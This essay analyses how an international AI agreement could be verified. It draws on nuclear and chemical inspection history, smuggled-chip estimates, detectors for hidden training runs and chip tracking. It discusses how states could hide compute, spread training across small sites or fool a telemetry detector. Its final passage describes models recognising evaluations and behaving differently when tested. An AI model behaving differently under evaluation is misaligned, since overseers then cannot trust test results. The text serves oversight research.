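### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

By 1998 the inspectors had removed all of Iraq's bomb-usable material and destroyed the plants and equipment of its nuclear programme. The IAEA had told the Security Council in October 1997 that it saw no sign that Iraq retained any practical capability to make nuclear weapons. Inspections ended in December 1998, when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not resume for nearly four years. Baute, who later led the agency's Iraq office, recalls that speculation then replaced findings. Satellite images could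 not show whether nuclear work was going on inside a building, and nobody could check defectors' stories.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. The IAEA looked for nuclear weapons, and a UN commission, UNMOVIC, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. *UN Weapons Inspections in Iraq* (Cortright, Millar and colleagues, 2003) reports that in their first two months the inspectors had unrestricted access, carried out more than 350 inspections and found no weapons of mass destruction.

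Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, gave the Security Council a fuller account on 7 March 2003, published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. His inspectors had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, 21 of them new to the agency. They had also tested the claims behind the accusation that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Design papers, purchase records and samples all indicated that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to import were for rockets, not for centrifuges as some governments believed. The inspectors also concluded that documents describing a sale of uranium by Niger were not authentic, after comparing their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government.

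ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. He noted that any verification involves some uncertainty and planned to continue inspecting, but the inspectors had to leave later that month, ahead of the invasion. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Its first leader, David Kay, said, "We were all wrong." A *Newsweek* column reprinted alongside Baute's article pointed out that the UN inspectors had been close to the truth.

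The governments that went to war had some reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had lied to inspectors for years. It had also destroyed equipment and documents in the summer of 1991 with no inspectors present. Baute calls this Iraq's most damaging act of concealment, because inspectors later had to dig in the desert to find out what had existed. Where records were gone, Iraq could not prove its claims even when they were true.

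Officials in Washington and London read such gaps as evidence of hidden stockpiles. But a gap is strong evidence only if a state that kept its weapons is much more likely to leave one than a state that destroyed them in secret. Both would have missing papers, so the likelihood ratio is probably close to one. The gaps were therefore a reason to keep looking, but they should have changed the estimate very little.

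The clean inspections in Iraq should have changed Western governments' views more than they did. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a government in late 2002 was 70 per cent sure Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and that three months of inspections had an 80 per cent chance of finding a programme if there was one. The clean result should have lowered the government's estimate to 32 per cent, which is less than half the original figure but still high enough to justify further inspections. In his memoir, *The Age of Deception*, ElBaradei recalls that Western officials criticised him strongly when he reported finding no evidence in January 2003. Hymans (2014), in a review of a history of the inspections, writes that Washington and London did not recognise the agency's success until after 2003.

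The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than for the others. Enriching uranium takes large plants and a lot of electricity, while a stock of chemical shells can fit in a shed. So UNMOVIC's failure to find chemical shells was weaker evidence that Iraq had none, and a careful government could have dropped its suspicions about nuclear weapons but kept some about chemical ones.

### Syria's chemical weapons

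Syria joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 2013 to avoid air strikes after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), and the OPCW oversaw the removal and destruction of those weapons.

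The OPCW did not conclude that Syria had given up everything. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that Fernando Arias, the OPCW's director-general at the time of the 2026 discoveries, said its staff had repeatedly assessed since 2014 that Syria was withholding information. The OPCW also found that Syria had repeatedly used chemical weapons during its civil war, and OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. An outside government would have been wrong about Syria only if it had taken "the declared stockpile is gone" to mean "Syria has no chemical weapons".

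The proof came after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors into the country. By early January 2026, OPCW teams had visited 23 sites and thought Syria might have been required to declare at least two of them. More than 100 sites beyond the original 26 were still under suspicion, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. In May, inspectors found weapons at several undeclared locations in the northern coastal and central regions. They recovered more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin and thousands of pages of documents, according to Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*. The rockets included the type used at Ghouta (UN Geneva, 2026).

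The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July and approved a plan for destroying some of the newly declared stock, the Associated Press reported. In August its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. In November a team identified equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons. By then the new government had handed over more than 100,000 pages of records, according to the pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

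The inspectors began to doubt Syria's declaration within about a year, but they could prove that Syria had kept undeclared weapons only after more than twelve years and a revolution. They also had evidence that inspectors under an AI agreement might lack. Syria's chemical attacks left victims and chemical traces, including at Latamneh in 2017, years after Syria had promised to give up its chemical weapons. But a state could use a forbidden AI model for intelligence analysis or weapons design without anyone outside noticing.

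### Baker's review of nuclear verification

These failures and disputes are well known, so they could make inspection look worse than it is. In a 2023 review, Baker took a broader sample and examined how often verification systems missed violations in three groups of nuclear agreements. In each group, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failures, but some of its weaker predecessors have.

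| Agreements | Strongest system | Its known record | Record of weaker systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | IAEA inspections with the Additional Protocol | Detected undeclared activities in Iran, the one known case of a state pursuing weapons under it | Missed secret facilities, research or purchases in six states |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian arms limits | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites under three treaties | One allegation of serious secret cheating | Several accusations, many of them ambiguous |
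| Nuclear test bans | A worldwide network of sensors | Detected all six known North Korean tests | Mixed evidence of an undetected violation in 1979 |

The allegation in the second row concerns the INF Treaty, a 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. Twenty-six years after the treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate, but he calls the timing ambiguous because an accusation does not show how long the cheating had gone on or when intelligence agencies first noticed it.

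Baker acknowledges that the absence of known failures does not prove there were none, because the public would not know about a state's well-kept secret. He gives two reasons to think such secrets are few. States want nuclear weapons partly for deterrence and prestige, which both require others to know about the weapons, and new leaders often have reasons to expose what their predecessors did.

South Africa supports the second reason and casts some doubt on the first. It built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and disclosed them only in 1993, according to SIPRI (2023), a research institute in Stockholm. South Africa was outside the NPT when it built them, so this was not a failure of NPT inspections. But it shows that a state can build and dismantle a small arsenal before telling the public.

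Both reasons are weaker for AI. A government that gained an advantage from a forbidden model might prefer to keep using it secretly. The disclosures in Iraq and Syria followed a war, a defection and a revolution. The United States and China are unlikely to lose a war and open their files to foreign inspectors, so a covert programme in either country could remain secret for far longer. The known cases probably overrepresent states that were weak enough to be exposed.

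The sample is also small. Iran is the only state known to have pursued nuclear weapons under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors there, helped by tips from other states, found traces of processed uranium at three undeclared sites. That is one detection in one known case, and a system that caught only one violator in twenty would have a 5 per cent chance of achieving the same record. Baker himself calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work. Under the American and Russian treaties, neither side is widely thought to have attempted the most serious violation, keeping far more weapons than the limits allowed. The monitoring may have deterred them, or they may not have wanted to cheat.

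Even the apparently strong record at declared sites depends on what counts as an attempted diversion. Baker writes that no state has attempted to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. This seems to leave out Iraq's crash programme, which targeted such material until air raids ended it. If a project under way counts, there has been one attempt, and inspectors did not learn of it for more than four years.

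### Do nuclear results carry over to chips?

Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation, and that acquiring enough weapons-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Chips are mass-produced and emit no radiation. An environmental sample can reveal past enrichment after a state has removed the equipment, but a data centre emptied of its chips may hold no trace of the models trained there.

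Another objection is that, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, whereas AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes before they happen. This is a serious objection to a treaty about what models can do, but a weaker one to a compute threshold, because chips, power and running time are physical quantities.

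Baker is more hopeful. He argues that preparation could make the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI rules through hardware no harder than those nuclear negotiators have already managed. This would include developing ways to check chips without exposing private data, and building a first, incomplete system that governments could expand quickly. His argument is mostly about whether states would accept such a system and could afford it, and a system that meets both conditions could still miss a hidden cluster.

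His history also shows that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and that failures, such as the one in Iraq, led to some of the improvements. The first AI agreement would have no such experience behind it, so its members should compare it with the early IAEA inspections at least as much as with the present ones.

### What base rate do the cases support?

Baker's figures give a rough estimate of how often those early inspections missed weapons efforts. He cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while non-nuclear members of the NPT: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. Inspections without the Additional Protocol missed the efforts of all but North Korea, where the first inspections found that the country had processed more plutonium than it declared.

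One detection in seven cases is a rate of 14 per cent, but with so few cases the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from below 1 to 58 per cent. About 185 states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. If the seven violators are the only ones there have been, 3.8 per cent of those states (7 in 185) cheated at some time. The early system would have caught one and given the other 184 a clean record, so a clean record would have lowered the estimated chance that a state cheated at some time only slightly, to 3.3 per cent (6 in 184).

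Most of the 185 never had the means to build a bomb, so including them makes the figure look reassuringly low. If only 50 had a realistic chance of building one, then 6 of the 49 with clean records, or 12 per cent, were cheating at some time. Using this smaller group almost quadruples the figure, and the historical record does not show which group a rival AI power belongs to.

A government, though, usually wants to know whether cheating is happening now. Suppose each of the six programmes stayed hidden for ten years, as Iraq's did. Over half a century, that is 60 hidden state-years out of about 9,250 for the larger group, or 0.6 per cent. For the smaller group, it is 2.4 per cent. These figures are lower because most violators did not cheat for the whole period. They would double if as many programmes have stayed secret as have been discovered.

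A government negotiating an AI agreement could use this range of roughly 1 to 12 per cent to challenge officials who start out nearly certain either way. It should then adjust for its rival's motives, since a state in a close race for a powerful technology has more reason to cheat than the average NPT member. It can't estimate an AI regime's detection probability from these cases, because that probability depends on how inspectors would find an undeclared cluster and how large a cluster a state could hide.

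## How much computing power could stay hidden?

A government needs to know roughly how large an undeclared cluster could be to judge how likely inspectors are to find it. With no AI agreement to study, the best substitute is the smuggling of AI chips into China, because prosecutors and journalists have documented part of that trade. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. Researchers measure the smuggled computing capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same capacity.

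### Counting smuggled chips

A smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) therefore estimates the trade twice, once from cases of diversion outside China and once from the resale market inside it.

The diversion estimate starts from a list of allegations in indictments and press reports, which add up to almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Two cases account for most of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 141,000 H100e, to a front company that passed servers on to China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would provide about 111,000 H100e. Courts have not yet tested most of the allegations,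 and some of the chips may never have reached China, so Epoch discounts the total before scaling it up to account for undetected cases.

For the resale estimate, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips, for example, the total would be 120,000. Epoch's median assumption is that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, which would raise that total to about 146,000.

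Epoch ran both calculations many times, drawing each uncertain input at random from its plausible range. The results, for all chips smuggled through the end of 2025, were:

| Estimate | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 H100e | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 H100e | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 H100e | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined median is about a third of the AI computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's. It is also close to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

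The combined interval is probably too narrow. Epoch averaged random draws from the two estimates, so a high error in one can cancel a low error in the other. That is reasonable if the errors are unrelated, but some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence, and both depend on what reporters could find. If one estimate is roughly right and the other wrong, and nobody knows which, the interval should run from about 200,000 to 2 million.

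Earlier estimates are similar but provide little independent support. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, projected the 2025 volume from that figure, and the two years total 452,000 H100e. Epoch's resale estimate also takes its structure and several of its ranges from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, the other two estimates share part of the error.

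### How much smuggling goes unnoticed?

The largest source of uncertainty about diversion is the detection rate, the share of diverted computing power that has been discovered. The main text of Epoch's report gives a median of 25 per cent and a 90 per cent interval from 10 to 80 per cent. A note to the report gives almost the same median but an upper bound of 60 per cent, without explaining the difference.

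Epoch does not publish a separate total for each detection rate, but a rough calculation shows how much the total depends on the rate. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro chips reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints of those ranges, plus the smaller cases, add up to about 190,000 H100e. Epoch also assumes that the reporting is about 80 per cent accurate, which reduces the figure to about 150,000. Dividing that by a detection rate gives the estimated total for that rate.

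| Detection rate | Implied total smuggled | Approximate share of world AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e | 7% |
| 25% | 600,000 H100e | 3% |
| 60% | 250,000 H100e | 1.2% |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e | 0.9% |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 80 to 60 per cent adds only about 60,000 chips to the estimated total, while lowering it from 25 to 10 per cent adds 900,000. Low detection rates therefore matter most to a government worried about hidden chips, but the evidence is weakest there. Epoch's median draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, in which investigators find about 25 and 33 per cent of cases respectively. Epoch argues that chip smuggling resembles fraud more than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The analogy is sensible, but nobody has checked it against chips.

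The probability of detecting a covert programme can differ from the detection rate for its chips. If a programme received its chips in ten shipments, each with an independent 25 per cent chance of being discovered, there would be a 94 per cent chance that investigators discovered at least one. But they might learn only that some company had bought banned chips. They would still have to connect the purchase to a forbidden training run, and they might do so after the chips were working.

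### Export controls are only a partial guide

The United States enforces its export controls without inspectors in China. Selling the restricted chips is legal there, so sellers can advertise and reporters can call them. A state running a covert programme would have no reason to advertise and could punish anyone who talked, so the resale evidence might disappear. Any detection rate inferred from smuggling would then overestimate the chance of detecting such a programme.

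Other differences mean that smuggling overstates how much cheating there would be under an agreement. Smugglers only have to get their chips past export officials, because nobody in China has to declare them on arrival. Under an agreement, companies would have to declare their chips, and inspectors on site would enforce that rule. The smuggled chips also belong to many buyers who want them for ordinary business, and a state would have to gather them before it could use them for one large run. The 660,000 is therefore an estimate of the chips that escaped American controls, and only some of those would be available to a covert programme.

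The estimate also leaves out computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. American rules generally permit such rentals, with restrictions on some users and uses. An agreement limited to chips on each state's own territory would not cover this rented computing power either.

### An estimate for a verified agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors released in July 2026, gives a more direct estimate. It recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate the existing ones and move them to data centres that both can audit. Participants in a forum discussion of the scenario quote the main figure from its supplement on covert projects. If the United States carries out its side competently, a well-run Chinese diversion effort that begins a year before the deal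 could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. This is an 80 per cent interval, so the forecasters see a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

The estimate concerns what China could obtain without the United States getting "unambiguous evidence of violation", and American officials might have strong suspicions well before that point. It also assumes a competent American government, which the smuggling record gives some reason to doubt. Subtracting every alleged chip from Epoch's median leaves about 360,000 H100e that nobody has publicly traced, or roughly 1.6 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. This is slightly above the top of the AI Futures range. The smugglers had no inspectors to evade, but they also mostly had no state programme to help them.

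According to a reply in the forum discussion, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 in the scenario. Applied to that stock, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. One participant put the median at 1.5 million before allowing for detection, while the branch of the scenario in which China attempts a covert project assumes about 500,000. These figures suggest considerable disagreement, or at least sensitivity to assumptions. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, Larsen (2026) acknowledges that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

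China would need its own estimate of what the United States could hide, and a given percentage would be many more chips in the United States than in China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. One per cent of their stock would be about 150,000 H100e, compared with about 20,000 H100e for one per cent of China's, including smuggled chips.

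### What could a hidden cluster do?

The table below gives the computation and power for several possible cluster sizes, using the same assumptions as the earlier example of ten thousand H100s. Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so the power figures are upper estimates for a cluster built in 2029.

| Hidden H100e | Share of 200 million | Operations in 100 days | Power for the chips alone |
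|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.05% | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 70 megawatts |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 350 megawatts |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 5.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,050 megawatts |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 9.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1,960 megawatts |

A state would need far less than 0.25 per cent of the world's chips just to carry out a forbidden run in secret. If an agreement set its compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a cluster of 500,000 H100e would pass it in about six days.

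Governments care at least as much about breakout time, the time a violator needs, once it starts cheating, to gain an advantage that others cannot undo. The hidden cluster looks much weaker on this measure. In the scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development, so a covert project with 500,000 would have about 1/200 of the open projects' computing power. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the forecasters expect such a project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The scenario puts the chance that it would both stay hidden and progress fast enough at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that a covert project would not be worth attempting.

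A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might gain from the agreement just because it slowed the United States, and could then run a covert project as well. The objection has force because, as the condition for deterrence in the section on clean records implies, a government that expects light punishment if caught may still attempt a project with a one-in-twenty chance of success. The 10 per cent figure measures only the danger that cheating succeeds, so it is a poor guide to how likely a state is to try.

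A violator with a breakout time of more than a decade would also need a continuing supply of new chips. Another participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion thread believes most AI chips break after about five years of use. If half failed every five years, a hidden stock of 500,000 would shrink to 125,000 in ten years. Each delivery of replacements would give someone another chance to notice the project.

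### Leaked algorithms

How much a covert project can do with hidden computing power depends heavily on how far it can use other people's algorithms. Better algorithms let a developer get the same result from fewer operations, and stealing or reading about them is far easier than smuggling chips. Plan A therefore proposes slowing algorithmic progress while allowing computing power to grow. A covert project cannot copy chips, so it falls further behind as the open projects add computing power.

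If the agreement freezes the open projects instead, a given amount of hidden computing power can become more valuable, because the violator's competitors stop improving. Suppose a covert project has one two-hundredth of the open projects' computing power, and leaked research makes each of its operations ten times as useful. The effective ratio stays at 1 to 200 if the open projects use the same research, but becomes 1 to 20 if the agreement forbids them to use it.

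How much computing power could stay hidden was one of the main points of dispute in the thread. One participant proposed dismantling the chip supply chain, arguing that governments can control factories and their machines more reliably than research because they are physical objects. Rebuilding them would take 10 to 20 years if the agreement collapsed. Someone on the project's side conceded that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that 100,000 hidden chips could matter a great deal in a world with hardly any, though they would matter little if everyone else had hundreds of millions.

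The participant who made the proposal was less worried. They thought that states serious enough to destroy their own factories would also be afraid to build dangerous AI in secret, and that espionage would have a better than 70 per cent chance of exposing a covert project. They also thought a secretly built system would have fewer robots and data centres to exploit in a world without a large computing industry. Someone else replied that fear doesn't remove the incentive to cheat, since each state could still gain power from an AI somewhat more capable than the agreement allows. That seems right, but it doesn't show how strong the incentive would be once states considered the risk of detection and retaliation.

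### Training spread over many sites

A cluster of 500,000 H100s would need 350 megawatts for its chips alone, which is hard to hide in one place. If the chips were split across fifty sites of 10,000, each site's chips would need 7 megawatts, and the sites could pass more easily for ordinary business premises. An important source of doubt is therefore whether a violator could train a single model across all fifty sites.

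The difficulty is communication between sites. In a conventional run, thousands of chips in one building work on different data and combine their results every few seconds over very fast connections. Links between cities are much slower. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about two trillion bytes at two bytes each. A connection of 10 gigabits a second would need about 27 minutes to transmit it, so the sites could not exchange it every few seconds. Developers can instead let each site train its own copy for some hours and then merge the copies. If the sites worked for six hours between mergers, a 27-minute transfer would add little to the total time. But the copies drift apart as they train, so the run may need more operations to reach the same quality, and each site must be large enough to hold a whole copy.

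Distributed training therefore weakens any regime that looks only for very large buildings, but it also gives the violator more sites that could be exposed. Suppose one large site would have a 60 per cent chance of exposure in a year. Dividing the chips among fifty sites lowers the violator's overall risk only if each site has less than a 1.8 per cent chance of exposure, assuming that the chances are independent and that exposing any one site ends the programme. The second assumption favours the inspectors, because someone who finds one site may not realise that it belongs to a larger system. The sites must also exchange data regularly, which creates further evidence.

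No one has tested how well an inspection regime would detect a state that distributes training across small sites. Because this kind of training is possible, a sensible government would lower its estimate of the chance of detecting small sites. It also would not assume that banning large undeclared buildings is enough to prevent large undeclared training runs.

### Chips made at home

Smuggling estimates cover chips that cross a border, so they miss the AI chips China makes itself, which never appear in a foreign exporter's records. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that American controls can succeed only if they prevent large-scale smuggling and keep Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC from producing a viable Chinese alternative.

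An agreement would have a different task, because it would have to count Chinese chips rather than prevent them. Plan A proposes to put auditors in the factories. Alexander considers control of supply the easy part because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories can make them. That does leave few places to watch, but every year the auditors would also need to account for the chips a factory discards as defective. If a country made 5 million H100e a year and its factories could hide 1 per cent of their output, a covert programme would gain 50,000 annually. After ten years it would have 500,000, as many as the scenario's covert project has, even if the country had hidden no chips at the time of the deal. The figures are invented, but they show why a one-off search for existing chips can't settle how much computing power could stay hidden.

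### How small is too small?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has drafted an agreement to prevent developers from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until they can do so safely. MIRI accepts that some chips would escape the agreement but argues that there would be too few to support a serious effort to build superintelligence.

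This argument depends on when the agreement starts. The world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a violator that hid between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of that stock would have had between 22,000 and 310,000 H100e. The same percentages of the scenario's 2029 stock give nine times as many. A covert project with 500,000 H100e would have about three-quarters of what xAI had at the end of 2025, and xAI's effort was serious. MIRI's claim is much more plausible for an agreement signed soon than for one signed after several more years of construction.

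Critics think even a small project could be enough. One of them argues in the AI Futures thread that researchers will probably discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. This critic would therefore restrict the publication of AI research as well as the use of chips. If the argument is right, the exact number of hidden chips hardly matters, because any wealthy organisation could have enough. Another reader assumes that a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. An H100 performs about as many, so 500,000 of them would match the raw processing of 500,000 brains.

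The brain comparison is a weak argument for imminent danger. It suggests that nothing in physics requires an enormous cluster, but nobody has a method for turning a chip into a working mind. A participant who defended Plan A replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, meaning that it helps only developers with large amounts of computing power. If so, a small project would gain much less from leaked research than its larger rivals would. Even then, the remaining tenth could be important over a long agreement, and past progress is uncertain evidence about an entirely new kind of discovery.

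Secrecy about algorithms wouldn't fully solve the problem either. One proposal in the thread would permanently station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Someone pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it in secret. The proposal's proponent mainly hoped that restrictions would delay such a discovery, and expected disaster to follow it in any case. An estimate of hidden chips can therefore reassure a government assessing a clean record only alongside an estimate of what those chips could do, and the second estimate needs updating as research advances.

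### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Inspectors can look for hidden computing power by accounting for chips or by finding the places that use them. To account for chips, auditors record how many each factory makes, follow them through sales and deliveries, and compare the total with what they find in declared data centres. The difference is the most chips a covert programme could have, even if nobody knows where they are.

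Alexander reports that the AI Futures team expects to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, most of them because they sit in enormous data centres and the rest through customer records. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast interview about Plan A, similarly give about 99 per cent as the share of AI computing power in large data centres that states could declare. They put the initial cost of monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars.

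Because the total stock is so large, even these high percentages leave many chips unaccounted for. An audit that accounted for 99 per cent of 200 million H100e would leave 2 million unexplained, four times as many as the covert project in the scenario has. To rule out a project of that size through accounting alone, the auditors would have to trace more than 99.75 per cent. Most of the missing chips might have an innocent explanation, such as breakage or poor paperwork, but the auditors could not tell from the total.

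Current records are much worse than that. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap shows how far an auditor would be from reconciling the two sets of records, but it does not measure smuggling, because customs services sometimes classify the same shipment differently. Similarly, in the Megaspeed case, the count showed that 50,000 processors were missing but not where they had gone, so Epoch allows for anything from none to all of them having reached China.

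*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a MIRI paper, describes two ways to confirm where chips are. Inspectors could visit and count them, which governments could start immediately, but this requires physical access. A mechanism on each chip could instead report its location remotely, which would reduce the need for visits but requires more advanced technology. With remote reporting, if 5 per cent of 200 million chips failed each year, 10 million would stop responding for ordinary reasons, and owners would need to hand over the broken chips to show inspectors that they had not been moved.

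Searching for buildings with satellite images and electricity data may reveal a site whose chips appear in no records, even if a state made the chips secretly. These methods work best on large sites, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence against fifty small ones. Searching also cannot give a total for hidden computing power, because nobody knows how many buildings remain to be found.

The searching government can do much of this work without the other side's consent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing power, which would remain available if a state refused access or left the agreement. Chip tracking, by contrast, depends on cooperation from factories and owners, and becomes less accurate each year that cooperation lapses.

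For a regime with limited money, chip tracking probably deserves priority while there are few factories and most chips are still in large data centres. Tracking can expose a programme wherever the violator puts it, including in the blind spot calculated earlier, which visits to declared sites would never reach. It becomes less useful once untracked chips are in circulation, so a government that starts late will depend more on intelligence about buildings and people. That government would also have more chips to account for. A 1 per cent gap in its accounts would mean 2 million H100e, compared with about 220,000 at the end of 2025.

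## What can be missed where inspectors do have access?

Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips, read the meters and question the staff. They can still mistake a forbidden computing job for a permitted one, or rely on a test in which a model behaved better than it would in ordinary use. A site that follows every rule may also, after a few years, produce models much stronger than the negotiators meant to allow.

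### Telling training from other work

Chips that train a model can also run inference, the use of a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. An agreement that limits only training therefore needs a way to tell the two apart. Otherwise a state could declare that a hall of chips is used for inference and then train a model there.

Training leaves a physical trace because it uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text. During inference, a chip passes data forward through the model. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

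*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a detector based on this difference and others. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already supply, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of them contains the model, its data or its code, so a company could share them without revealing its main secrets.

The two researchers recorded these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs included training, inference and unrelated work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The detector correctly classified 98.2 per cent of 30-second samples in runs it had not learned from. It caught 98.9 per cent of the samples from training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the rest. Accuracy falls against a party that knows how the detector works, to between 43 and 87 per cent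 in some tests.

Even a detector that is right 98 per cent of the time produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 workloads that the host state has declared as something other than training, and 5 of them are forbidden training runs. The detector will normally flag all 5, but it will also flag 2 per cent of the 9,995 permitted workloads, which is about 200. An alarm therefore raises the probability that a workload is forbidden from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 40, and a government that accused its rival based on one alarm would almost certainly be wrong.

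At the false-alarm rate Rahman and Tajdari measured, the example would produce about 306 false alarms instead of 200. They also report that 97 per cent of the samples flagged as training were training, but most of their runs (867 of 1,404) were training runs. In the example, only 5 in 10,000 workloads are, so only about 1.6 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If inspectors investigated all 205 alarms with an independent method that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would be left with about 5 real cases and 10 false ones, few enough to visit each one carefully. But if they had time to investigate only 50 alarms, chosen at random, they would have a 24 per cent chance of examining the alarm from any particular forbidden run. They should then use 24 per cent, not the detector's 98 per cent, as the detection probability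 when they work out what a clean record proves.

Each investigation also causes political friction, because it may mean asking a company about a customer's confidential work. The host state will complain, correctly, that nearly all the alarms are false. Inspectors could respond by setting the detector to flag only the most suspicious workloads. Rahman and Tajdari designed it to allow this adjustment, and they expect a regulator looking for covert training to accept more false alarms than a cloud company would. Two rival governments might agree on a setting between those two, and the published record would not show how many violations the detector missed as a result.

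Watching for longer should help, but perhaps not much. A 100-day run contains 288,000 samples of 30 seconds each, and if the errors were independent, a few minutes of readings would be enough to classify almost every workload correctly. The errors are probably correlated, though, because a simulation that resembles training for 30 seconds is likely to resemble it all week.

The detector also recognises training without distinguishing permitted runs from forbidden ones. At a site that hosts declared training runs, inspectors would still have to find out which run each chip was working on and how much computation that run had used. The detector is most useful where the host has declared that no training takes place.

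The largest experiments used eight chips, while a forbidden run would need thousands. Larger runs may be easier to detect, since chips that train a model together exchange data in distinctive patterns, and the detector recognised training spread over several chips more easily than training on one. But the study assumes hardware that stops the site's operator from forging the readings or replacing the monitoring software. Building that hardware is part of the research that Baker and colleagues consider unfinished.

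### Can inspectors trust a test of the model itself?

An agreement may also require tests of a finished model, for example to check whether it can help someone make a weapon or tries to escape its operators' control. These tests have a weakness that power meters don't, because a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

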